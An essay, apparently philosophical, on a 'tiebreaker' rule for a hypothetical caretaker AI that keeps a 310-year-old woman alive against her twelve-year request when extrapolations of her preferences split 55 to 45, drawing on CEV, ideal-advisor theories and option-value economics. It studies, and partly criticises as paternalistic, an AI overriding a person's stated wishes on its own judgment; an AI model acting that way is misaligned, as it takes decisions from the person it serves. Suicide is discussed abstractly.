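# Keeping a person alive when their extrapolated preferences conflict: the argument from the irreversibility of death

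## The rule and the case it is meant for

Extrapolating a person's preferences means working out what they would want if they knew more, thought longer and knew themselves better. Some writers on artificial intelligence have proposed that a very powerful AI should serve these preferences, because what people ask for often rests on a mistake. But a person may have more than one extrapolated preference on a given question. An AI might extrapolate the same woman's preferences in two equally reasonable ways and get opposite results. If the question is whether she should die, one proposed rule, called the tiebreaker, is that the AI should keep her alive, because death can't be undone, whereas she can still die later if keeping her alive turns out to be a mistake.

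The rule is meant for a caretaker AI that can keep people alive indefinitely and aims to serve their extrapolated preferences. No such system exists, and the people in its care would live in the far future. The rule is a tiebreaker for the AI to follow, not advice to anyone about their own life. A reader who is thinking of ending their own life can reach a crisis line in most countries.

### Fred and the two boxes

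The usual illustration of extrapolation is a small one from Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks a friend for that box, but the friend knows the diamond is in box B. A friend who hands over box A has done what Fred said without helping him. Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition.

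We can describe what went wrong in several ways. Fred will be disappointed when he opens the box. He will later wish he had chosen differently. He wanted the box with the diamond all along, and would have asked for box B had he known the diamond was there. All three descriptions agree in Fred's case, but the first two can't apply to someone who has died, because the dead feel neither disappointment nor regret. A caretaker AI that looked only for later regret would find it among people it had kept alive and never among people it had let die, so letting people die would always look like the safer policy. The AI therefore has to ask what the person would choose if they knew more.

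To answer that, the AI builds a detailed model of the person's mind, makes a specific change to it, and predicts what the changed person would choose. For Fred, the change is one added fact. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, describes three kinds of change: more knowledge, a wider range of arguments, and better self-knowledge, perhaps with some extra self-control. A man who wants revenge on a rival family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to a civilization. Someone who campaigns against green shoes out of apparent goodwill might stop after seeing how much of their motivation was bitterness toward the people who wear them.

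*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2012), by lukeprog and crazy88, traces the idea of extrapolating a person's preferences back to Henry Sidgwick in 1874 and through John Rawls and Peter Railton in the twentieth century. Philosophers in this tradition typically wanted to define what is good for a person, and a definition has to give a plausible answer in every case. Someone building an AI uses extrapolation only to find out what is good for a person, and it may not produce an answer. The builder then needs a fallback, such as the tiebreaker.

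Yudkowsky also asks a harder question, which is what Fred would want the code of a benevolent AI to look like if he were a hunter-gatherer who had never heard of AI. Fred would need years of education, and he would have to answer moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask. Different possible futures of the same Fred would probably produce different AIs. This is called path dependence, meaning that the result of the extrapolation depends on the route the AI takes to reach it. An extrapolation run is one particular way of idealizing a person, with its own sequence of facts, arguments and experiences. Divergence means that different runs of the same person end in opposite wishes.

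### A proposal about humankind

The essay was mainly about humanity as a whole. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is what humankind would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had done more of our growing up together. "Coherent" means that the AI acts only where the extrapolated wishes of many people agree. Yudkowsky meant this as a starting procedure, and humanity's extrapolated wish might well be to replace it.

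Yudkowsky introduced three measures of how unreliable an extrapolation is, which he admitted were ad hoc. Spread is unpredictability, as when the best available forecast gives a 30% chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when a person would not want the banana if they got it but would complain indignantly if they didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. At short distance, they would readily agree once they heard the explanation. At medium distance, they would need a long education first, after which the answer would seem obvious. At long distance, they would find the wish incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thought that one human acting for another should stay at short distance, and he trusted only an AI to go further.

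Yudkowsky wrote that where humanity's course is unpredictable, with significant spread, CEV should "leave options open, waiting for our decision". If spread and muddle grow too large, a young AI should leave the problem pending rather than guess, and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in an orderly way.

Yudkowsky also wanted a "no" to count more readily than a "yes". Suppose there is an 80% chance that our remote future selves will value cheesecake hugely, for reasons nobody today could follow. He thinks this may be a poor reason to fill present lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecake that exists. An instruction to act loses force much faster than a warning against acting as distance and spread increase.

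It is easy to see the tiebreaker in all this. Death closes every option a person has, and an extrapolated self that opposes it looks like a voice from the future calling "stop". The support is thinner than it looks, however. Yudkowsky was writing about the future of a species, and he said explicitly that the AI would extrapolate a population's volition and not any one individual's. He even argued against starting from individual volitions, because a collective procedure can later hand decisions over to individuals, whereas an individual procedure could never turn itself into a collective one. (That is an argument from irreversibility too, but it concerns the design of institutions.)

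He also changed his mind within the essay, over two days by his own account. He demoted the rules on coherence and influence, which include the preference for "no", to optional arrangements for what he called a "Nice Place to Live". His reason was that building them in from the start might make the programmers' first design too hard to replace. He did not demote the line about leaving options open, since it belongs to his explanation of CEV itself.

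The LessWrong wiki entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes a remark by Yudkowsky that is closer to the case of one person. He says that an AI extrapolating a single human should act only on the coherent parts of that person's volition. Where the extrapolation has several stable end points, the AI should "hold satisficing avenues open, not try to decide itself". A satisficing avenue is one that is good enough without being the best. Yudkowsky applies the idea here to an individual instead of humankind, but he does not mention death.

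Arbital gives the example of a diner who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One sensible way to help is to let the diner choose the toppings and make sure only that the pizza is not poisonous. This both respects the diner's choice and keeps their options open. Granting a request to die would respect the person's choice but remove every later one, so an AI instructed to do both could not follow both instructions. This case therefore needs its own rule.

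Arbital presents CEV as far too difficult a target for the first advanced AI. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats CEV as a historical precursor and does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to a coherent end point. *Position* (2026) objects that CEV requires solving the entire extrapolation problem, and proposes a floor of accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness that no extrapolated wish could override. The tiebreaker is narrower than this floor because it applies only where a person's extrapolated wishes already conflict. It still assumes that an AI can run the extrapolations and read the results, as does the example that follows.

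### Ilse

Ilse is 310 years old and healthy, in a world where medicine has defeated aging. She has been asking to die for twelve years. Her caretaker AI has run 100 extrapolations of her. In 55 of them the extrapolated Ilse endorses her death, and in 45 she does not.

The details of the case rule out easy answers. Ilse has no illness for the AI to cure, and old age will not settle the matter for her. Twelve years is too long for a passing mood. The AI cannot dismiss either group of runs as a few freak results.

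The figure of 55 is a count of outcomes among the runs that the AI happened to carry out, not a 55% chance that death would be right for her. A different selection of starting points and routes might have given 48 or 61. A split like this appears to be spread in Yudkowsky's sense, but we cannot tell from the totals alone whether muddle or distance lies behind it.

One could still treat the runs as voters. lukeprog and crazy88 discuss a model of this kind, adapted from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI simulates many versions of one person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths of development, and seats some of them in a parliament where they vote and trade. They offer it as a reply to the philosopher David Sobel, who objected in 1994 that a person has too many idealized selves, with conflicting advice and no obvious way to combine it. If Ilse's 100 runs sat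 in such a parliament and simply voted, the AI would let her die. The tiebreaker would therefore do more than break ties, since it would overrule a majority of ten.

That majority may not deserve much deference. lukeprog and crazy88 concede that the result could depend on which selves are in the parliament. If most of the lives a person could live would drive them insane, a random draw might fill the parliament with insane versions of them. They also leave unanswered another of Sobel's objections, that an idealized self, used to a far better existence, might judge the ordinary self better off dead merely by comparison. Some of the 55 could have voted for that reason. But the votes of the 45 are open to similar doubt, since an extrapolated Ilse might endorse living because of abilities or pleasures that the real Ilse will never have. These doubts weaken the vote without showing which side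 should have won.

### The argument for keeping her alive

Applied to Ilse, the tiebreaker is the conclusion of a short argument:

1. Ilse's extrapolation runs conflict over whether she should die, so her extrapolated preferences do not settle the question.
2. If the AI lets her die and this is a mistake, nobody can ever revise it.
3. If the AI keeps her alive and this is a mistake, the AI can revise it later by letting her die.
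4. When a person's extrapolated preferences do not settle a question, the AI should avoid the mistake that nobody can revise.
5. So the AI should keep Ilse alive.

Survival is open to revision only if Ilse has a real possibility of dying later if she still wants to. Even then the revision is partial, because if the AI ends an unwanted life, it cannot give back the years she spent in it.

The argument depends heavily on a value judgment about which mistake to avoid. Permanence does not by itself make a mistake serious, since burning a shopping list is permanent but hardly matters. Someone could accept everything the argument assumes about death and still hold that the AI should compare how bad and how likely each mistake would be before it gives permanence any special weight.

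The claim draws support from option value, the extra value of a choice that leaves later choices open while new information may still arrive. *The Option Value of Life* (Burri 2019) applies this idea to a person's own survival. It treats death as an irreversible withdrawal from an investment and staying alive as a way to keep one's options open.

Yudkowsky's preference for "no" adds little here, because the AI can read the 45 runs as a "no" to Ilse's death or, equally, the 55 runs as a "no" to keeping her alive against her will. The only difference is that the AI can later reverse a decision to keep her alive, but it can't reverse her death.

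One objection to the rule is that Ilse's runs may never agree, in which case the AI would postpone her death forever and force her to live. Another is that Ilse has been speaking for herself for twelve years, and an AI that lets simulated versions of her outweigh her own words is paternalistic.

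## Finding out what kind of disagreement there is between the extrapolations

The extrapolations of Ilse's preferences split 55 to 45. The case for keeping her alive is that a later decision may be better, and how likely that is depends on why the extrapolations disagree. If they rest on different guesses about a fact, the fact may come to light, but if they went through the same arguments in different orders, there may be nothing left to discover. The disagreement has at least five possible causes, and an AI could tell most of them apart by changing one thing at a time and rerunning the extrapolations.

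### Five causes of a split

A missing fact is the easiest cause of disagreement to deal with. Suppose Ilse's oldest friends left for another star ninety years ago and nobody knows whether they arrived. Some runs assume they did and others assume they didn't. The AI can repeat all 100 runs on each assumption. If nearly all of them favour living on one assumption and death on the other, the original runs differed only about the expedition, not about what matters to Ilse.

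Her choice may also be unpredictable even when the AI knows every relevant fact. Yudkowsky called this spread. An extrapolated Ilse who is almost evenly torn might decide one way after a good night's sleep and the other way after a bad one.

Or the result may be path dependent. In some runs Ilse first considers that a life, like a story, can be complete, and the people who would miss her then seem like loose ends. In other runs she thinks of the people first, and the idea of a complete life then seems a matter of taste. To separate path dependence from unpredictability, the AI can present the same material in ten different orders and run each order ten times. If every order produces five or six endorsements of death, the order makes no difference and the choice is unpredictable. If five orders produce ten endorsements each, four produce none and one produces five, the total is again 55, but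 the order almost entirely decides the answer.

Ilse's own preferences may also conflict. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, divide a person's preferences into four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. Ilse wants relief from the sameness of her days, is halfway through a dictionary of a dead language, and thinks of herself as someone who keeps promises. One run may favour her want for relief and another her commitment to keeping promises. Theories of idealization often give priority to the higher layer, such as a spiteful person's wish to be rid of their spite. But that wish is also a preference, and it isn't obvious why it should override the others.

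Such a conflict can also arise between different times of life. Bricker (2014), in *Prudence*, imagines a man who achieves every goal he set in his youth but in old age looks back on those pursuits with disgust and considers them vain. He lived well by his early standards but wasted his youth by his later ones, and it is unclear which standards should be used to judge his whole life. The AI faces this problem if extrapolations from Ilse as she was at 80 give different results from extrapolations from Ilse as she is now.

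Finally, Ilse's reasons may be impossible to compare. A life that has reached its end and a life that goes on to things nobody can foresee may each be good in its own way, with no common scale for weighing them. If so, she could know all the facts, hear every argument in every order, and still have no answer.

Several of these causes may contribute to the split in the same 100 runs. The AI should probably settle the factual questions first and see how much of it remains.

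### Why more idealization may not help

The disagreement may not disappear if the AI gives the extrapolated Ilse more knowledge and more time. Philosophers who define a person's good by what they would want with full information have often assumed, roughly, that it would. *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel 1994) calls the approach unworkable, and part of its argument concerns experience.

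As lukeprog and crazy88 explain it, Sobel claims that a person can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can bias how they experience another. An ideal Ilse would therefore have to live each possible life in turn, lose her memory after each one, and get all the memories back at the end. But remembering a life is different from living it. A hermit's contentment might look like numbness to her once she also remembers a century in a crowded city. Sobel adds that the process might drive her insane.

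gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the debate, replies that Sobel holds the ideal self to a standard of never making a mistake. Without that standard, a rough comparison of lives will do, as it does in ordinary decisions. This is a good reply on behalf of a caretaker AI, which needs only a usable estimate. It helps least in a case like hers, though, because a rough method is least reliable where the result is close.

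Connie Rosati, another critic of these theories, raises an objection that better simulation would not remove. Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's work, explains that choosing licorice ice cream over peach leaves a person's tastes unchanged, while choosing between a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness means choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. The objection is that an adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have no personality of their own left on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, and points out that the objection applies to knowing everything, not to knowing as much as the person can know. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, accepts a version of the objection, that full information would require a person to occupy conflicting points of view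 at the same time.

The caretaker AI avoids this impossibility by running 100 separate extrapolations, none of which has to see life from every perspective. But the conflict then arises among the hundred extrapolations instead of within one adviser. In *Too many cooks*, Horne (2022) presents this as a dilemma in which either one ideal self finds many different lives equally attractive and cannot choose among them, or many ideal selves disagree. Horne's example is an environmentalist whose ideal selves include a marine biologist and a violent eco-terrorist, each of whom is consistent, fully informed and appalled by the other.

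Horne also considers whether some further standard could pick out one ideal self as the best. Standards such as coherence or elegance can't. If they are part of what makes a self ideal, every ideal self already meets them, and if they are not, they come from outside the person. Closeness to the actual person is a more plausible standard, but there are several ways to measure it. If the AI looks at Ilse's request, the closest run may be one that endorses death, and if it looks at her three centuries of habits and attachments, the closest may be one that endorses life. The AI also idealizes Ilse because she might be mistaken as she is, so closeness to her actual self may not make a run better.

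The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a related difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences, such as having a first child, teach people what they could not have learned in any other way and also change what they care about. Before the experience, a person cannot assess it by imagining it, and afterwards they assess it with different preferences. An AI could reduce the first problem by simulating Ilse going through the experience, but it would still have to decide whether her earlier or later preferences count.

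A person who learns more may also have a change of heart that the information allows but does not require. Shemmer describes a fully informed self who has a religious conversion of this kind and wants the original person to convert too, although converting would be unreasonable from the original person's standpoint. Shemmer proposes that an informed self should give only advice the actual person could in principle reasonably accept, meaning that someone the person has good reason to trust could see the justification for it. A caretaker AI could set aside the runs that fail this condition, which would remove some bizarre conversions, but plenty of runs on both sides might pass.

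Further idealization could widen the split. A LessWrong post, *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, observes that people with fiercely opposed ideologies behave much alike in everyday life and differ most over what they would do with complete power. It concludes that coherence gets harder to achieve the further one extrapolates, and suggests finding what people agree on first and extrapolating afterwards. The post is about humanity, and its conclusion may not hold for a single person, but the AI can check. If Ilse's runs agree after a simulated year of reflection and diverge after a simulated thousand, the extrapolation is producing much of the disagreement.

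### Telling her about the order effect

An optimistic reply to path dependence is that a well-informed Ilse would know the facts about herself, including whether her view depends on the order in which she heard the arguments. Few people are happy to hold an opinion just because they heard one argument before another, so she would keep reflecting until she reached a view that didn't depend on the order.

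This may well work where the effect is shallow, such as when the first argument weighs more only because it is easier to remember. But the reply depends on there being only one stable view to reach. If one extrapolated Ilse endorses death, another endorses life, and each learns about the other, each may conclude that the other got stuck early on and remain as settled as before. Similarly, people who learn that they would have loved a different town if they had grown up there do not usually stop loving their own.

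The explanation must also be given at some point in the order and worded in some way. Arbital allows for this in its example of a diner with circular pizza preferences. One could work out what the diner would ask for after learning of the circularity, but if the answer varies wildly with how this is explained, Arbital recommends falling back on something simpler, such as the topping the diner would enjoy most. Ilse has no such fallback, because it makes no sense to ask whether she would enjoy living more than being dead.

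The AI can test the optimistic reply on its own runs by explaining the order effect early in some and late in others, in several wordings. If the split becomes roughly 85 to 15 in the same direction every time, the explanation has removed much of the path dependence. If an early explanation gives 70 to 30 for death and a late one gives 70 to 30 for life, the timing of the explanation is another source of path dependence.

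### Ties and lives that can't be compared

When neither of two options is better than the other, they may be exactly equal, or they may be impossible to compare. The philosopher Ruth Chang, among others, uses a small-improvement test to tell these cases apart.

Suppose Ilse's life could end this year, with her work finished and her goodbyes said, or she could join a new settlement and live there for another century. After full reflection, she thinks neither life is better. Now suppose her house at the settlement also has a view of the sea, which slightly improves the second life. If the two lives had been exactly equal, the view would make the second better than the first. But Ilse might reasonably think that a sea view doesn't settle whether she should live another century, in which case the two lives were not equal to begin with.

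If the first life (A) and the second (B) were equal, then the second with the sea view (B+), being better than B, would also be better than A. But B+ is not better than A, so A and B are not equal. Chang thinks such options may be "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal, while other philosophers call them incomparable.

The test can mislead if Ilse is merely unsure. Someone who can't tell which of two suitcases is heavier will still be unsure after adding a sock to one of them, even if that one is a kilo heavier. The AI should therefore use the test only after it has dealt with missing facts.

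Guesswork, chance and order can all lead some well-informed selves to recommend one life and some another, so such a split doesn't by itself show that the lives are incomparable, contrary to a comment on *Against utilitarianism*. A better approach is to repeat Ilse's runs with the sea view included. If every extrapolated Ilse had considered the options exactly equal and picked one at random, all 100 should now choose the settlement. If the count stays near 55 to 45, they did not all consider the options equal. The AI would then have to look at what each extrapolated Ilse believes, since one may be convinced that her choice is better while another finds the options incomparable and simply picks.

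The tiebreaker's reason for keeping Ilse alive is that it keeps her options open. In an exact tie, that reason is enough, however small it is. If the two lives are incomparable, a small reason doesn't settle the choice, just as the sea view didn't, so a defender of the rule has to show that open options are worth a lot.

### How close the split has to be

Whoever writes the rule must also decide how divided the runs have to be before it applies. It could apply only to an exact tie, to any split within a band (say, when between 40 and 60 of the 100 runs endorse death), or whenever even one run disagrees with the rest. If the AI follows the majority in all other cases, the three versions give these results:

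| Runs endorsing death | Exact tie | Band of 40 to 60 | Any dissent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 | keep alive | keep alive | keep alive |
| 50 | keep alive | keep alive | keep alive |
| 55 | let die | keep alive | keep alive |
| 65 | let die | let die | keep alive |
| 99 | let die | let die | keep alive |
| 100 | let die | let die | let die |

With Ilse's 55 to 45 split, only the exact-tie version follows the majority, and it is the only true tiebreaker. The band in effect requires at least 61 runs to endorse death, and the any-dissent version requires all 100. The lower half of the band never changes the outcome, because when 42 runs endorse death, for example, the majority already favours life. There may be good reasons to require more than a bare majority for something irreversible, as some clubs do for expelling a member. But those reasons concern how bad a mistake would be, and calling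 the rule a tiebreaker obscures that.

The exact-tie version is also hard to defend, because it would almost never apply. Even if each run were equally likely to go either way, 100 runs would split evenly only about 8% of the time, and 101 runs never would. It seems wrong for Ilse's life to depend on whether the AI chose an even number of runs.

A band makes more sense because a narrow majority may be an accident. If the AI drew its 100 runs at random from a large and evenly divided set of possible runs, at least 55 of them would endorse death about 18% of the time. That is too often to treat Ilse's result as a clear majority. The any-dissent version can't be justified this way. It lets one odd run veto the rest, and the AI is more likely to find such a run the more runs it carries out.

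All three versions count runs without measuring how strongly each extrapolated Ilse feels. Arbital notes that CEV need not be a majority vote, since a few people with strong preferences might outweigh many with weak ones. If the 55 endorse death with a strength of 2 out of 10 and the 45 oppose it with a strength of 6, the totals are 110 for death and 270 against. But lukeprog and crazy88 warn that comparing such numbers is a problem even within one person, because a 6 may not mean the same to two different versions of Ilse.

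Horne discusses the Borda count, which needs only rankings and gives each option points according to its place in each voter's order. Suppose the AI offers three options: death, her present life, and a new life at the settlement. First place earns two points, second place one and last place none. The 55 all rank death first, the settlement second and her present life last. The other 45 all rank death last, with 25 putting the settlement first and 20 putting her present life first. The settlement wins with 125 points, against 110 for death and 65 for her present life.

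A yes-or-no vote would have hidden this compromise. But the AI drew up the list of options, and could have changed the winner by leaving the compromise off the list. Horne also worries that selves on the winning side of a vote may have reasons that contradict each other. One extrapolated Ilse might endorse death because her life has been a success, and another because it has been a failure. The actual Ilse would then have little reason to feel bound by their joint verdict.

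A band looks like the best of the three triggers, but the cause of the split should matter more than its size. If she endorses death in 80 runs, but a message due from her friends next spring could change her mind in most of them, it makes sense to wait for the message. No message will help if the split is 50 to 50 because her reasons are incomparable.

### What waiting can settle

The case for waiting is strongest when the extrapolations disagree because facts are missing, provided that those facts are likely to become known and that the AI can't get them sooner through simulation or research. A message can settle what Ilse doesn't know about her friends, but she may have to live for decades to learn what she doesn't know about herself.

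If Ilse's choice is unpredictable, waiting won't reveal an answer that was already settled. She will decide something on a given day, but she might have decided otherwise a day later. The AI could ask her many times and see whether her answers settle down. If they keep changing, the AI has no more reason to trust the latest answer than the first.

Path dependence is harder still. While the AI waits, the actual Ilse will meet people and ideas in one particular order, and what she ends up wanting will be a product of that order. It should not be treated as the answer the runs were meant to find. Waiting may help with inner conflict, since people do sometimes reconcile their commitments, but one commitment may also just wear down the other. If her reasons are incomparable, only a choice can settle the matter, not further evidence.

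Horne thinks that a person is free to choose which ideal self to follow, since none has more authority than the others. The choice then changes who the ideal selves are. Someone who commits to one path and later considers another is no longer the person who first had the choice, because switching would now mean breaking a promise and abandoning work. If Ilse joins the settlement, any extrapolation of her ten years later will start from a woman with neighbours and a half-built house. Living on can therefore create an answer where none existed.

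The caretaker AI will strongly influence that answer. Kanwal and Tran argue that preferences form through interaction, so an AI that serves a person's preferences also helps to produce them. In their model, a person's circumstances, beliefs and preferences at each step depend on those at the previous step, on what the AI does, and on how it presents things. They draw on psychological research, such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's finding that people judge a medical treatment more favourably when they hear its survival rate than the equivalent death rate. Ilse might answer differently if the AI asked whether she would like another ten years than if it asked whether she was willing to put off dying for another ten years. People also tend to value an option more after choosing it, most often when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. If Ilse agrees to wait, she might come to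 favour living partly because she agreed.

One response is to let the AI do only what every version of the person would accept. Kanwal and Tran discuss such a criterion from Carroll and colleagues, which permits a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences in question. They object that inaction always passes, so an AI following the criterion would often do nothing. In Ilse's case, the criterion would also give opposite results for the same wishes, depending on how the medicine works. Inaction keeps her alive if she can live on without help, but lets her die if she needs a treatment against aging every year.

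Kanwal and Tran instead propose several limits on an AI's influence, one of which is reflective endorsement. An AI's course of action meets this condition if the person does not strongly object to how things went, judged by the preferences they have at the end. This rules out a lot of manipulation that people later resent, but it doesn't settle whether Ilse should live or die, because either course can meet it. What happened will fit her last preferences if the AI grants her request, and also if it refuses and she comes to enjoy the settlement. An AI could also easily meet the condition by controlling whom she met to make her content, which is why the condition needs the separate limits on manipulation that Kanwal and Tran propose.

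Suppose the AI waits thirty years, runs 100 new extrapolations and finds that 80 favour living, up from 45. Ilse may have learned something, or the thirty years may have turned her into someone with different wishes. To find out which, the AI can go back to its model of the earlier Ilse and add only the facts that have come to light since. If about 80 of those runs favour living, the new facts explain the change. If the number is still about 45, living through those years changed her, and the AI can't cite the new result as evidence that the earlier Ilse was wrong. It should then simulate the same thirty years with other companions and other ways of putting the question, to see how much of the change it caused.

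## Working out what it is worth to keep the choice open

If the caretaker AI waits a year for news, Ilse has to live through a year she has asked not to live. Whether the wait is worth it depends on how likely the news is, how much she would gain from it, and how bad the year would be for her. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1970s, first for forests and later for factories, and Burri has applied their results to staying alive.

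### From forests to factories

Economists advising on whether to develop wild land often replaced its uncertain future benefits with their average and compared the totals. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that this leaves out the value of being able to decide later, when more is known. In the simplest version of their model, which Fisher restates in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997), a landowner chooses in each of two periods whether to develop the land or preserve it. Development is permanent, so choosing it in the first period settles the second as well. If the owner preserves the land at first, they can choose again in the second period, after learning what it is worth.

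The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a forest that could become farmland. Preserving it in both periods is worth 320 in total if it contains very valuable genetic information, and 60 if the information turns out to be worth much less. Preserving it in the first period and clearing it in the second is worth 140 either way. If the two outcomes are equally likely, a promise to preserve the forest forever is worth 190 on average. Waiting for the news and then choosing is worth 230, because the owner keeps the forest if it is valuable and clears it if it isn't. Clearing the forest today would therefore be the better choice only if it were worth more than 230, not just more than 190.

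The difference of 40 is the quasi-option value. It equals the average value of the best choice made after the news, minus the value of the best choice made before it:

E[max(preserve, develop)] − max(E[preserve], E[develop])

The value of keeping the choice open can't be negative, because someone who waits for news is free to ignore it. The value can be zero, however, and the OECD points out that delay gains nothing if it does not reduce ignorance.

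Claude Henry, a French economist, reached a similar result in the same year. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, summarize it as saying that a rational person who expects more information before a later choice will take a less irreversible position today. The choices people made in their experiment strongly supported this. There are exceptions when people can choose how much to invest, although Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, consider the genuine ones rather special. The original result covers all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to keep a person alive.

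*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke 1980; journal version 1983) extended the idea to business. A firm should commit to an irreversible project only if delay would cost more than the chance that it will regret the commitment multiplied by the size of the mistake. Suppose a firm is considering a factory that uses a lot of oil, just after the oil exporters have formed a cartel. If the firm waits and the cartel collapses, it can build next year and has lost only a year's profit. If it builds now and the cartel lasts, it is stuck with the wrong factory. The reason to wait therefore comes entirely from the possible bad news. Bernanke adds that uncertainty doesn't affect the decision if it is unlikely to shrink soon.

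In *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck brought this work together and compared an investment opportunity to a financial option, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share later at a fixed price. They also discussed suicide for about two pages. Burri reports that they thought people in despair tend to expect the future to be as bleak as the present and overlook the chance of improvement. They suggested that religious and social taboos might usefully correct for this. Burri disagrees, because a taboo puts just as much pressure on someone whose suffering will not ease. She thinks it is better to relieve the suffering and help the person see why their situation may be less dire than it looks.

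### Burri's argument for staying alive

Burri imagines a patient just diagnosed with an incurable, progressive disease. The patient has a 90% chance of severe pain for years and a 10% chance of only mild symptoms. Their life as a whole would have a value of 500 if they died today, 400 if they lived with years of severe pain, and 600 if they lived with only mild symptoms.

The patient can live on for a while, find out how the disease develops, and decide then. If waiting does not reduce the value of the patient's life, that life is worth 500 in the bad case, where the patient can still choose to die, and 600 in the good case, or 510 on average. This is 10 more than dying today, so the patient should stay alive for now, even though a bad future is nine times as likely as a good one. Without the option to decide later, living on would be worth only 0.9 × 400 + 0.1 × 600 = 420, which is 80 less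 than dying today. But if doctors needed a long and painful period to find the right mix of medicines, that could easily reduce the value of waiting by more than 10 and reverse the result.

Burri gives three conditions for staying alive to have option value. The person must be able to postpone the decision, dying must be irreversible, and there must be uncertainty about how good the rest of life will be, with more information coming while the person can still act on it. If Ilse could not die later, for example, learning that her life had become worse would be of no use to her.

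Being able to die later may not protect a person from what they fear. Burri describes someone who has fallen in love with their best friend's partner and expects to betray the friend, which they believe would damage their life beyond repair. Dying after the betrayal would not undo it. If Ilse feared that she would break an important promise within the year, the AI would have to count that as a reason against waiting.

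The argument also needs a value for death itself. Burri starts from the deprivation account, which holds that death is bad for a person to the extent that it takes away a better life than the one they have lived. The philosopher Frances Kamm thinks this is incomplete, since someone might reasonably prefer a longer life even if it contained no more good overall. She suggests that no longer existing could be bad in itself. If she is right, the AI has a reason to keep Ilse alive that doesn't depend on what it might learn later.

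Burri replies that living longer would not help much with such an evil. If the evil grew forever, it would be infinite however long Ilse had lived, and if it approached a limit, it would eventually get there anyway. If it stopped when the universe ended, our ancestors would be worse off than we are merely because they died earlier, which seems wrong. Burri thinks people who want the longer life in such a case are following a habit of thought that makes sense only when the future is uncertain. This seems right to me as far as option value is concerned.

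 This justifies setting the value of being dead at zero.

### The calculation in two periods

Burri's appendix contains a small model of the argument. Living through the waiting period is worth −*c*, and news arrives at the end of it. The news is good with probability *q*, in which case the rest of the person's life is worth *G*. Otherwise the news is bad, and living on would be worth −*B*. Being dead is worth zero in every period.

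1. Dying now is worth 0.
2. After good news, the person lives on and gets *G*, which is better than 0.
3. After bad news, the person can live on and get −*B*, or die and get 0. They choose 0.
4. Waiting is therefore worth −*c* + *q* × *G* + (1 − *q*) × 0, which is −*c* + *qG*.
5. So waiting is better than dying now if *qG* is greater than *c*.

For waiting to be worthwhile, the chance of good news times the gain from it must exceed the harm of the waiting period. Burri's version counts the suffering avoided by death as a benefit, instead of setting the value of death at zero. This doubles the difference in value between the two choices but doesn't change the threshold.

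The value of keeping the choice open does not depend on how bad the bad news would be (*B*), because the person would not have to live through it. Burri calls this the good-news principle. It reverses Bernanke's result because death is now the irreversible investment, so the news that would make someone regret it is good news about life. The probability of bad news still matters, since a higher probability makes good news less likely. *B* would also matter if the person could not die promptly after the bad news.

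Burri concedes that people in despair rarely weigh their future in this calm way. But a caretaker AI could, and the formula only has to guide the AI's policy.

### Ilse's next year

Suppose an unwanted year of life is worth −1 to Ilse and recovering her wish to live is worth 20. If she has a 10% chance of recovering it during the year, waiting is worth −1 + 0.1 × 20 = +1, so the AI should wait. At 4%, waiting is worth −1 + 0.04 × 20 = −0.2, so it should not. The break-even point is 5%. We would need evidence about how often people change their minds to judge whether 10% is realistic.

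At 4%, there is still option value, but only in one of two senses. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, distinguishes two quantities that economists had often treated as the same. Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value is what the news is worth to someone who has decided to wait. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is how much better waiting is than the best immediate choice, or zero if it is no better. Suppose that living on would be bad for Ilse on average. At 10%, the news is worth 2 to her, and 1 remains after subtracting what she loses by living through the year. At 4%, the news is worth 0.8, but nothing remains, because dying now is the better choice. So a defender of the tiebreaker who shows only that keeping the choice open has some value has not shown that the AI should keep it open.

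The figures of 1 and 20 matter as much as the 10%. The break-even chance is simply the cost divided by the gain:

| Cost of the year | Gain of 5 | Gain of 20 | Gain of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 10% | 2.5% | 0.05% |
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 60% | 15% | 0.3% |

The right-hand column is a problem because Ilse might live for thousands of years. If the AI counts all of them at full value, a one-in-a-thousand chance is enough to justify another year, and the AI could hardly ever rule out a chance that small. It could avoid this by counting distant years for less. Burri mentions Jeff McMahan's view that a person has a weaker interest in a future self with whom they share few memories and concerns. Ilse may have little in common with the woman she would be in three thousand years. But the size of the discount is a matter of judgment, and the AI could get almost any answer by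 adjusting it.

The chance must also cover the same period as the cost. If Ilse's 10% chance is spread evenly over ten years, only 1% falls in the first year, so that year is worth −1 + 0.2 = −0.8. An AI that resolved to wait for up to ten years would put her through about nine and a half unwanted years on average, for an expected gain of 2. Bernanke makes this point about uncertainty that will not shrink soon.

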